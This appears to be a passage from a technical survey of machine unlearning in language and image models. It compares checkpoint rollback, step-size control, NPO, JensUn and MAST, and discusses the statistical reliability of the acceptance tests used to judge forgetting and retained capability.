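A high value means that the forget loss responds strongly to changes in the layer and the retain loss responds weakly. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The ratio uses only the lengths of the two gradients, not the angle between them, but first-order damage depends on their dot product, as the two-weight example showed. Two layers can therefore have the same ratio even if the gradients are at right angles in one and parallel in the other, and only updating the second causes first-order damage.

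When a test fails, the cycle makes a smaller change. Ranjan and colleagues' program instead edits more of the network, because its test fails when the model has forgotten too little. They measure retained capability after each round but don't reject a round, however much capability is lost. They also don't describe restoring the weights before a new round. Their pseudocode labels the starting weights of every round θ₀, which would mean each round starts from the original model, but the text only mentions repeating the updates.

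They offer a proof that expansion is safe. Adding a layer cannot worsen the best step available under a given limit on the rise in retain loss, because every step that was possible before remains possible. This is correct to first order, but the program doesn't search for that best step. It follows a weighted sum of gradients, which can do more damage when more layers are free to change.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's questions about world facts. Both scores measure word overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 10.

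| Layers edited | Forget set still reproduced | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Top 1 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Top 2 | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Top 4 | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Top 8 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| 12, from all parts of the network | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| The 4 earliest | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| Chosen by iterative expansion | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Increasing the number of edited layers from one to four lowered memorisation by 0.93 without reducing retained knowledge. Increasing it from four to twelve lowered memorisation by only another 0.14 and reduced retained knowledge by 0.11. Choosing the wrong layers was much worse than choosing too many, since editing the four earliest did the most damage and achieved the least forgetting. If these figures are right, a program that adds layers gradually and stops in time avoids some needless damage.

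There are reasons to doubt these results. The final memorisation score of 1.24 equals 0.124 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the example threshold of 0.05. Either the run used a looser threshold or it ended without meeting its target. The results also omit the number of layers it finally edited. Ranjan and colleagues list the same four scores, with the same standard deviations, for the original model on each of four datasets, which independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce.

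### Going back to an earlier epoch

The methods described so far use a test to decide what to do next. A simpler option is to save a checkpoint from each epoch and choose one after the run ends. The best-known example is SCRUB with its Rewind step, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues developed for image classifiers (*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, 2023).

Rewind corrects excessive forgetting. If someone asks a company to delete their photographs, the unlearned model should make about as many errors on those photographs as a model that never saw them. If its error rate is much higher, an attacker can infer that the photographs were in the training data, for example by noticing that the model fails badly on one picture of a cat but recognises other cats.

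Retraining would reveal the right error rate but would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect new examples of the same kind as the forget set, such as other pictures of cats.
2. Run SCRUB to the end and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the new examples.
4. Return to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

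For instance, if the final model gets 22% of the new examples wrong, and its error on the forget set after each of five epochs was 5%, 14%, 24%, 41% and 60%, Rewind chooses the third epoch. The estimate is reliable only if the final model is sound. If SCRUB has damaged recognition of cats in general, the reference is too high and Rewind returns a model that still forgets too much.

To test the method, the researchers trained an attacker to distinguish forgotten images from images the model had never seen. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they deleted 100 images of one class from a ResNet classifier. The attacker was right 78.0% of the time against SCRUB's final model, 58.7% after rewinding, and 54.0% against a retrained model. SCRUB did not need to rewind in the other three settings in the comparison.

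Results for very small forget sets were less clear. When a larger network had to forget 10 images, rewinding lowered the error on the forget set from 45% to 40%, still far above the 19% of a retrained model, and the attacker's accuracy rose from 56% to 61%. With 20 images, the error fell from 29% to 23%, close to the retrained model's 19.5%, and the attacker's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 49.5%. The attacker's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 to 20 points, so neither 5-point change in it is strong evidence of an effect.

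Rewind doesn't measure retained capability. This could matter because SCRUB ends with extra passes over the retain set to repair damage, and a checkpoint saved before those passes lacks the repair. But in the two experiments with small forget sets, the error on ordinary test images rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points after rewinding.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), which concerns language models, uses a different selection rule, taking the last epoch at which the retained score is above 0.8. If the scores over six epochs are 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.74, the rule selects the fifth epoch, even though the score fell below the threshold in the fourth. The rule also assumes that the model has forgotten more by later epochs, which need not be true. The chess study avoids this assumption by choosing the state with the least unwanted skill among all those within its tolerance. Like Yang and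 Yeung's first limit, 0.8 is an absolute threshold, which a model may fail before any unlearning.

### Choosing afterwards or testing during the run

Choosing a checkpoint after the run leaves the training program unchanged. The tests can run later, in parallel or on another machine, and the owner can change the tolerance without repeating the unlearning. Choosing later also allows comparisons that are impossible during the run, such as Rewind's, which uses a reference that doesn't exist until the last epoch ends.

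Saving a checkpoint after every epoch takes more storage and can waste training. Twenty checkpoints of a model with 8 billion parameters take 320 GB for the weights alone, compared with at most 32 GB for the cycle. If the damage rises above the tolerance in the third of 20 epochs and stays there, the remaining 17 produce nothing usable. With a test after each epoch, the run would have ended at that point or continued with a different update.

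Selection is also limited to models that the run produced, however many checkpoints are stored. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and three successive updates achieve equal amounts of forgetting but add damage of 0.004, 0.030 and 0.002. The total damage in the three saved models is then 0.004, 0.034 and 0.036, so only the first is acceptable. The only saved model that includes the third update also includes the second. The cycle would have rejected the second update, restored the first model and tried something else. If it then found an update with the same forgetting and damage as the third, it would have achieved twice the first model's forgetting with a total damage of 0.006.

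One could try to keep the third update by adding the difference between the third and second models to the first, an approach similar to Model State Arithmetic. But the program calculated that update for the damaged second model, so it may have a different effect on the undamaged first model. The combined model is a new candidate and needs its own test. Further training might also repair the damage, but like combining models, it goes beyond selecting a saved checkpoint, and it may bring back the unwanted knowledge.

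However, a strict test during the run can reject steps in a run that would end well. In the experiment on names, the first subtraction reduced the average score for the retained types from 0.464 to 0.280. A test that allowed a 5% loss relative to the original model would have rejected that step, yet the run finished with a retained score of 0.493. Testing only after each subtraction and the addition that follows it would have been more lenient. The first pair would have passed, with 98% of the original score kept, but the second would have failed with 87%, although the next addition more than made up the loss.

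A developer can combine the two approaches by accepting or rejecting each forgetting step together with its repair, and keeping every accepted checkpoint. After a failure, the program could continue for a limited number of steps and restore the last accepted model only if the loss persists. Xie and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but they come from weights chosen by hand, and they don't show what the run would have achieved if it had gone back after the second pair and tried a smaller subtraction.

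## Experiments on the speed of forgetting and its cost

The cycle shortens its steps after a failure, so it forgets more slowly than the same method would without tests. The delay is worthwhile only if shorter steps preserve the model's capabilities. Apart from one sweep of PTP-U's settings, the experiments on this question use methods without rollback, so they provide only indirect evidence about the cycle.

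### Three measures of speed

Speed can mean forgetting per step, per unit of computing, or per point of capability lost. Steps are easy to count, but their size and the computing they require vary between methods, which makes them hard to compare. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) report that one step of their method OrthoGrad on an image classifier takes 29.8 trillion arithmetic operations when it trains all the weights and 17.7 trillion when it trains only a small adapter. The adapter version therefore uses less computing overall even if it needs 1.6 times as many steps.

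Chen and colleagues' results for PTP-U show how much the measures can conflict. The table uses Llama-3.1-8B's average WMDP accuracy and assumes that the published running times apply to this task.

| Method | WMDP points removed | Minutes | WMDP points per minute | MMLU points lost | WMDP points per MMLU point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTER | 29.3 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| ASU | 30.1 | 15.3 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 2.8 |
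| NPO + KL term | 23.2 | 17.3 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| RMU | 27.4 | 24.9 | 1.1 | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| PTP-U | 31.1 | 35.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

PTP-U takes the longest to run but loses the least capability, while the other four methods rank in the same order on both measures. A developer who unlearns once before a release can easily spare half an hour, but someone who handles deletion requests all day might prefer ALTER, which is faster. Other studies got much better results from RMU, so the ranking may not hold outside this paper.

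### What larger steps cost in PTP-U

Chen and colleagues varied PTP-U's cap on progress per round from 0.05 to 1.00 and measured the final models. The last column gives the MMLU points lost per additional WMDP point removed, relative to the row above.

| Cap | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MMLU points per WMDP point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.05 | 68.37 | – |
| 0.05 | 40.68 | 66.84 | 0.08 |
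| 0.25 | 28.99 | 63.80 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 25.92 | 58.84 | 1.6 |

The number of MMLU points lost per WMDP point removed rises about twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom. The last figure is rough, because the published uncertainty at the middle setting is 0.79 points on WMDP and 0.68 on MMLU. If the results at 1.00 are equally uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 3, which is still well above 0.26. The worked example also predicts a rising rate. With damage of 4x², each further unit of progress adds damage at a rate of 8x, and the lower bound on retention damage grows in a similar way.

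Part of the increase may come from the test, because a model that is already close to guessing can lose more knowledge without its score falling much further.

The sweep also doesn't compare slow and fast forgetting at the same end point. Every fact has to fall by 0.69, so a cap of 0.05 requires at least 14 rounds if each edit achieves its target, whereas a cap of 1.00 allows the whole reduction in one edit. If all the runs reached their thresholds, the large edits probably overshot them. The model with the smallest cap kept more capability partly because it forgot less. Showing that small steps themselves preserve more capability would require comparing two caps that end at the same WMDP accuracy.

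An owner can still use the sweep to choose a setting. With a tolerance of five MMLU points, the caps of 0.05 and 0.25 both pass, and the model forgets more at 0.25. With a tolerance of two points, only 0.05 passes, and at that cap the model still answers 41% of the hazardous questions correctly.

### Why gradient ascent diverges faster than NPO

PTP-U explicitly limits its progress, while in simpler methods the learning rate and the forget loss determine how fast the model changes. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to slow what they call catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the TOFU authors, model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble a retrained model.

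"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" attributes the collapse to how fast the model diverges from the original. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the two can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Under negative preference optimization (NPO), it grows only with the logarithm of that number, which the paper calls "exponentially slower".

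A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a forget-set answer by 1 nat at every step. After a fall of D nats, NPO multiplies the step by its weight, which is now 2/(1 + e^(βD)). Adding up the time spent at each level gives the number of steps that NPO needs:

t = D/2 + (e^(βD) − 1)/(2β)

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
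|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 5 steps | 6 steps | 76 steps |
| 10 nats | 10 steps | 14 steps | 11,000 steps |
| 20 nats | 20 steps | 42 steps | 243 million steps |

As β approaches zero, t approaches D, so NPO becomes gradient ascent, as Zhang and colleagues prove in general. With β = 0.1, NPO barely slows down over the first 10 nats, which make the answer 22,000 times less probable. With a low β, NPO can therefore do a lot of damage before it slows down.

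Later work mostly confirms these findings. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that the retain loss under plain gradient ascent exploded within tens of steps and that utility was zero at the checkpoint tested, so it excludes gradient ascent from its comparison of 14 methods. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tracks how strongly each update affects forgetting and retention. NPO's effects on both were smaller than gradient ascent's and levelled off much sooner, so the model forgot less and retained more. A larger β strengthened this pattern.

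Opinions differ on whether NPO solves the problem. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) groups it with gradient ascent as a cause of uncontrolled optimisation and severe loss of utility. "Uncontrolled" seems too strong for a loss with a lower bound, but Xiao and colleagues showed that NPO can do severe damage. Fast divergence may also fail to produce proper forgetting. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that gradient ascent systematically fails to forget in overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data.

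### Starting slowly

NPO starts forgetting at full speed and then slows down, whereas JensUn, introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025), starts with almost no forgetting pressure. JensUn trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to match the original model's outputs on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and cannot exceed log 2.

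The speed at the start depends on q, the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". Singh and colleagues calculate the size of the forget gradient at the model's output, before it converts its scores into probabilities:

- with the KL divergence, 2(1 − q);
- with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q).

When the model gives the target refusal token a probability q of 0.001, the size of the gradient is about 2.0 with the KL divergence and 0.007 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon gradient rises to about 0.31 when q is near 0.3, then falls again as the model learns the refusal. The retain gradient is zero at the start, so it doesn't oppose the first updates, which are large with the KL divergence. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, answer quality dropped early and never recovered with the KL divergence, but stayed nearly constant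 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The experiments tested the methods on 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every rewording of the question. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the unlearned Llama-3.2-3B's answer to the original model's, with ties counted as half.

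| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 27 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 37 |
| KL divergence | 1.0 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 48 |

How much forgetting harms a model depends heavily on which capability is measured. For each MMLU point lost, the KL method lowered forget accuracy by 50 points and JensUn lowered it by 40. For each point of win rate lost, the reductions were only about 5 points for KL and 38 for JensUn. If a cycle had tested only MMLU, the two models would have looked almost equal, even though the KL model often repeated single tokens in its answers.

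Singh and colleagues also varied the weight of the retain loss and plotted forgetting against MMLU, repetitiveness and win rate. They report that JensUn lay on the Pareto front throughout, meaning no competing setting was better on both forgetting and utility. Its advantage was smaller on RWKU. Using JensUn to unlearn ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini lowered accuracy on questions about them from 78.6% to 6.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 60.8% to 42.4%.

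### When no step length is acceptable

Shortening a step helps only if some step in the same direction makes the model forget enough while staying within the tolerance. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where no tested step length did both. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, first with worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. They then tried to remove the model's ability to solve harder problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability, while preserving its performance on GSM8K and other kinds of harder problems.

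Each run took 50 steps of gradient ascent. The table shows how many problems were solved when the updates changed all the weights and when they changed only those selected by MAST, the researchers' own method.

| Learning rate | All weights: forget, of 150 | Retain, of 200 | GSM8K, of 256 | MAST: forget | Retain | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 | 45 | 77 | 188 |
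| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 80 | 184 | 41 | 79 | 188 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 | 56 | 172 | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 7 | 13 | 37 | 78 | 185 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 71 | 182 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 58 |

When all weights were trained, the lowest learning rate barely affected the target ability. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ removed about half of that ability, but it also lowered the model's scores by 10.5 points on the retained problems and 6.25 points on GSM8K. Raising the rate to 7 × 10⁻⁶ caused the model to collapse.

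Suppose the owner allows a loss of three points on each retained test and wants the model to solve at least eight fewer target problems. The cycle would reject the update at 5 × 10⁻⁶, restore the checkpoint and accept the update at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Further updates of the same kind would probably bring the model closer to the damage that led to the rejection. Rollback would undo that damage without making the model forget. Zhou and colleagues did not test rates between 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ or longer runs at lower rates, so one of these untested settings may still produce an acceptable model.

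Changing the loss did not help. With a retain loss, the model solved 44 target problems, 74 retained ones and 187 from GSM8K, so it had hardly forgotten anything. NPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave nearly the same result as gradient ascent, with 23 target problems, 54 retained ones and 168 from GSM8K solved. If the researchers used Adam or a similar optimiser, this may be partly because the optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels some of NPO's slowdown.

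MAST changes which updates the program proposes. It scores each of the model's 112 attention matrices by

s = ρ · log(1 + ‖Δ‖²) · (1 + |c|)

Here Δ is the change that reinforcement learning made to the matrix, ρ is the share of that change outside the main directions of the original weights, and c is the cosine between Δ and the forget gradient. Gradient ascent then updates only the 96 highest-scoring matrices. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model solved eight fewer target problems, a statistically significant drop, with no significant loss on either retained test.

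The ranking probably explains less of this benefit than the paper suggests. When only 96 randomly chosen attention matrices were updated, the model solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems at a similar level of forgetting, slightly fewer than the 190 with MAST but far more than the 172 when all weights were updated. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the rest of the network. Averaged over the model, ρ was 0.9998 and c was 0.005, so the score mainly reflects how much reinforcement learning changed each matrix.

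The selective updates also change the model's weights less. At the same learning rate and number of steps, the full update was 3.5 times as long, so some of its extra damage comes from its size alone. Performance also drops sharply under MAST when the learning rate rises from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. On a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, MAST preserved the GSM8K score but lowered the score on the retained problems by 8.5 points when it removed nine target problems. That update would also have exceeded the tolerance in the example above.

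### Sudden jumps and the interval between tests

Damage and forgetting can both rise abruptly, which makes it hard to decide how often to test. Shamsian and colleagues saw this when they made Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model, unable to transcribe one speaker. They planned to stop when the model got 75% of the speaker's words wrong. The error rate stayed low for the first epochs and then rose sharply, often from below 60% to above 80% within one epoch. With the unlearning method OrthoGrad, the final error rate averaged 96% over five speakers.

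They conclude that the exact threshold hardly matters, because 60% and 80% usually select the same checkpoint. This is convenient if more forgetting does little harm, as with OrthoGrad, which raised the error rate for other speakers only from 11% to 14%. It is a serious problem if damage also rises suddenly. SCRUB made the model fail completely on every speaker, and with one test per epoch, a run like that could go from too little forgetting to a ruined model without producing a usable checkpoint in between.

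Rollback lets the program search within an epoch for the last acceptable step. Suppose an epoch has 64 steps, the model passes its test at the start and fails at the end, and damage only increases in between. The program can return to the start, run 32 steps and test again. It then runs 16 more steps, continuing from there if the model passed or from the last good checkpoint if it failed. Repeated halving finds the last acceptable step with 6 tests and 63 repeated steps, whereas testing after every step would take 64 tests. Fewer tests also give a bad model fewer chances to pass by luck. The search works only if each rollback restores the full training state.

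A jump in a measure that takes little compute, such as the forget loss on each training batch, could trigger the extra tests. The program would then test rarely while little changes and more often once forgetting accelerates.

### Comparing methods at a fixed limit on damage

Because the three measures of speed can disagree, a fair comparison has to hold something constant, and Shamsian and colleagues chose forgetting. In one experiment, an image classifier had to forget 5,000 random training images, and each run stopped once accuracy on those images had fallen to about the level of new images. The original model scored 81.1% on new images. OrthoGrad, which removes the part of the forget update that conflicts with any single retained example in the batch, scored 78.2%. A method that uses only the average of the retained examples scored 75.5%, but took less than half as long as OrthoGrad.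 This kind of comparison doesn't work when a method never reaches the target. SCRUB finished sooner than either method, but its accuracy on the images it was meant to forget had not fallen at all.

The alternative is to hold damage constant by running each method until loss on the retain set has risen by a small preset amount, then comparing how much the models have forgotten. This matches how an acceptance test works, with the preset amount as the tolerance. It also favors methods that avoid damage. If the runs include no training on the retain set, good repair cannot mask the damage from careless updates.

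However, the choice of limit can determine which method removes more. In Zhou and colleagues' sweep, with a limit of three points on each retained test, MAST removes 17 target problems and full gradient ascent removes 3. With a limit of 11 points, full gradient ascent removes 23, while MAST stays at 17 because its next tested rate causes collapse. Few people would want to use a model that had lost as much as the looser limit allows, so the tighter limit is more informative.

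A method may look destructive only because its learning rate is too high. A lower rate might keep the loss on retained data almost flat, though the run would take much longer. Each method therefore needs its own tuning, and the comparison should report how much compute each one used.

Models with similar damage and similar forgetting can still differ in how long the forgetting lasts. JensUn's models after 200 and 400 steps had forget accuracies of 0% and 1%, and both had win rates close to the original model's. When Singh and colleagues trained them further on the retain set, forget accuracy rose to 23% in the 200-step model but only 3% in the 400-step model. A cycle that stopped at the first model to meet its forgetting target would have missed the benefit of the extra steps.

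## How reliable the acceptance tests are

An acceptance test can reject a harmless update, in which case the cycle loses time and takes a shorter step than necessary. It can also accept a damaging update, and the damage then becomes part of the checkpoint that later rollbacks restore. None of the studies below measured how often either mistake occurs during a full cycle of unlearning. The evidence is indirect and comes from the statistics of model evaluation, audits of finished models and an experiment in which models edited their own weights.

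### Sampling error and paired answers

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 64% accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 1.5 points for 1,000 questions and 0.4 points for MMLU's roughly 14,000. An acceptance test compares two scores, which adds to the error. If each model answered its own 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so a one-point tolerance would be well within sampling error.

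Giving both models the same questions helps a great deal. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the models question by question. Let d_i be the candidate's score on question i minus the reference model's score, and m the number of questions. The average difference and its standard error are

δ = (1/m) · Σ d_i

SE = √( Σ (d_i − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the candidate gets 30 wrong that the reference model got right, and 20 right that the reference model got wrong. Its accuracy has fallen by one point, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Without pairing, the same precision would take about nine times as many questions. Pairing works because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

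A candidate's measured loss can be below the tolerance when its true loss is not. If the true loss equals the tolerance, the candidate passes about half the time. A stricter rule accepts a candidate only if its measured loss plus 1.64 standard errors is within the tolerance. This limits the chance of accepting a candidate whose true loss is at or above the tolerance to about 5%. The table applies this rule to a tolerance of one point, assuming that 5% of answers change between right and wrong.

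| Questions | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, about one MMLU subject | 4.3 | 1.4 | a gain of at least 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.7 | a gain of at least 0.2 points |
| 14,000, all of MMLU | 0.6 | 0.2 | a loss of at most 0.7 points |

With 1,000 questions, the strict rule would reject a completely harmless candidate about 60% of the time. A test this small cannot enforce a one-point tolerance without also blocking most good updates.

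These calculations assume that the questions are independent. A test of forgetting needs many rewordings of the same question, and these are not independent, because a model that knows the fact tends to answer them all correctly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work showing that standard errors can be more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for such groups. With errors three times as large, 1,000 answers are worth only about 110 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for the groups by resampling whole questions, together with all their rewordings, when it estimates the error.

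### Repeated tests

Errors accumulate when the program tests many candidates. If a test wrongly rejects 5% of harmless updates, the chance of at least one false rejection in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. False acceptances accumulate in the same way, and they add to the losses allowed at every step when each candidate is compared with the last accepted model. Setting separate limits for each ability also increases the number of tests. If a harmless candidate had to pass independent tests on all 57 MMLU subjects, each with a 5% false rejection rate, it would fail at least one 95% of the time.

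The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false acceptance at 5% over 20 tests, each test can have an error rate of at most 0.25%, which raises the safety margin from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors. On all of MMLU, with a one-point tolerance, this lowers the largest measured loss that passes from about 0.7 to 0.5 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and concludes that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

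This correction assumes that the candidates don't depend on the test questions, but in the cycle they do, because each rejection changes what the program proposes next. Suppose that every candidate truly loses two points, the tolerance is one point, and the program compares the measured loss with the tolerance on 1,000 paired questions. Each candidate then has about an 8% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 candidates passes is about 81%. The accepted model would be no better than the rejected ones and would only happen to score better on those questions. Shorter steps reduce the true damage, so the cycle is less prone to this problem than a program that retries at random, but it still favours candidates whose measured loss happens to be lower than their true loss.

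Drawing new questions for each test weakens this effect. A more formal method, the reusable holdout, keeps a working set and a reserved set of questions and compares the scores on them after each test. It reports the working score if the two agree closely, and otherwise reports the reserved score with random noise added. This reveals little about individual reserved questions, so the program can use them for many more tests. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" also limits the information revealed, since 20 such results contain at most 20 bits. The simplest protection is a final set of questions that nobody uses until the run has ended.

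### Reserved problems in a self-editing experiment

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used a reserved set of this kind. They aimed to improve a model at mathematics rather than make it unlearn something, but their procedure also involves proposing a change, testing it and deciding whether to keep it. They let Qwen3.5 models write code that changed their own weights directly, without gradients or an optimiser.

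In the second protocol, the 27-billion-parameter model could try its edits on practice problems. The surrounding program then tested the chosen edit once on 256 reserved problems that the model could not read, using two answers per problem from each version. After seeing the result, the model decided whether to submit the edit. Of the first eight sessions, three ended with no edit, and in two more the model withdrew its edit after that test. Fan, He and colleagues tested the three submitted edits on another 490 problems, with eight answers per problem.

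| Session | Change in the reserved check (standard error) | Decision | Change on 490 new problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 (1.2) | submitted | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | +6.6 (1.5) | submitted | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 5 | +0.2 (1.2) | withdrawn | not tested |
| 6 | +0.2 (1.2) | withdrawn | not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 (1.2) | submitted | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check, but in the final test the edit from session 1 achieved almost nothing and the edit from session 8 was the best of all. Sampling error could explain the shortfall in session 1, but it is unlikely to explain session 8, where the two results differ by nearly three standard errors. The check cut off answers at 4,096 tokens, whereas the final test allowed 16,384, so they measured somewhat different abilities. A larger reserved set would not have removed that difference. The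 withdrawn edits were never evaluated on the final test, so it is unknown whether the model was right to withdraw them.

In an earlier session without a reserved check, the model measured a gain of 7.3 points from its final edit on 39 practice problems that it had also used to develop the edit. On the 490 new problems, the gain was 1.1 points. The two tests again had different token limits, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

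The 9-billion-parameter model made the simpler mistake of testing its edits only on problems it already failed, where accuracy could not fall. The edit it submitted reduced accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. Likewise, an acceptance test for retained capability can detect lost answers only on questions the reference model gets right.

### Separate criteria and a verdict for each run

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, applied several criteria to the same unlearned model and refused to let a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records each and then tried to remove 200 of them. The records were abstracts of scientific papers or passages from books. A checkpoint passed only if it met all of these conditions:

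- **Membership:** a score based on the model's prediction loss cannot tell the forgotten records from records it never saw. The measure is AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random record from one group above a random record from the other, and it must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- **Targeted change:** the loss on the forgotten records rises by at least half as much as it would after retraining, while the loss on the retained records changes by at most a fifth of that amount.
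- **Retained capability:** perplexity rises by at most 10% on both the retained records and separate test text.
- **A valid run:** training finishes without a numerical failure or a batch loss above 20.

A 10% rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.095 nats per token, almost twice the tolerance in the chess study. Gulati and Wunder fixed the thresholds before the confirmatory runs and judged each of three random seeds separately. A setting passed if all three seeds passed, failed if all three failed, and was otherwise inconclusive.

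Before judging any unlearning method, Gulati and Wunder checked the membership test on models retrained without the 200 records. On the scientific abstracts, the retrained models passed, with an average AUC of about 0.47 for both model families. On the books, the averages were 0.12 and 0.26, so the test would have rejected models that had never been fine-tuned on the forgotten passages. The comparison books came from a different population, so a larger sample of them would only have made the false rejection more certain. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the same source as the forgotten ones, Qwen's average rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

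With Llama on the abstracts, exact retraining met every condition for all three seeds. No tested setting of gradient ascent with a retain loss, NPO with retain training, or SCRUB passed. Gradient ascent changed the model too little when weak and ruined it when strong. At four of its seven learning rates, the average AUC was within the permitted range, so a membership test alone would have counted the deletion as successful, but average perplexity on retained records had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million.

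Averaging over seeds also hid failures. At one learning rate, the averages met the limits for targeted change and retained capability, but only one of the three checkpoints met both limits, and none passed the membership test. An owner releases a single model, so a good average across several models is not enough.

Sampling error can push a perfect deletion outside the permitted range. With 200 forgotten and 300 comparison records, the measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.026 when the true value is 0.5, so this would happen about 6% of the time. That is too rare to explain the failure of every approximate method, but it could turn a pass into an inconclusive result. The findings also cover only small models with trained adapters and runs of at most 100 updates. Gulati and Wunder don't claim that the three methods fail in general, and none of the methods they audited used rollback.

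Ordinary changes to a model can also affect the criteria. Routine training on 200 new records, with nothing deleted, changed the loss on the forgotten abstracts 13% as much as retraining did. If a developer combines unlearning with other updates, the test needs a comparison model that received only those other updates.

### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

A model can choose plausible answers on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write a sentence. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 methods for removing biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They used multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and tests that require written answers, namely GSM8K's word problems and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

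NPO and RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 28% and 27%. In one example, both models chose the same wrong option, but when they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an incoherent phrase. The NPO model also scored much lower than the RMU model on GSM8K and IFEval. Fan, Wang and colleagues call this over-forgetting and argue that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU cannot fully capture it.

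The cause is that the test program compares only the scores that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. NPO had pushed all four scores close to zero and given much higher scores to meaningless tokens. The model would write those tokens in normal use, but the program leaves them out of the comparison. RMU mostly changed how the four letters ranked and left their scores in a more normal range.

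MMLU scores did reflect some of the damage. They were 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, a gap larger than any reasonable tolerance. Tests with written answers add the most information when MMLU scores are close, as in Singh and colleagues' comparison of JensUn with the KL method. They can also prevent a false rejection. Direct preference optimization, which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer, did not clearly beat methods such as NPO on MMLU, but its results on the tests with written answers stayed close to the original model's.

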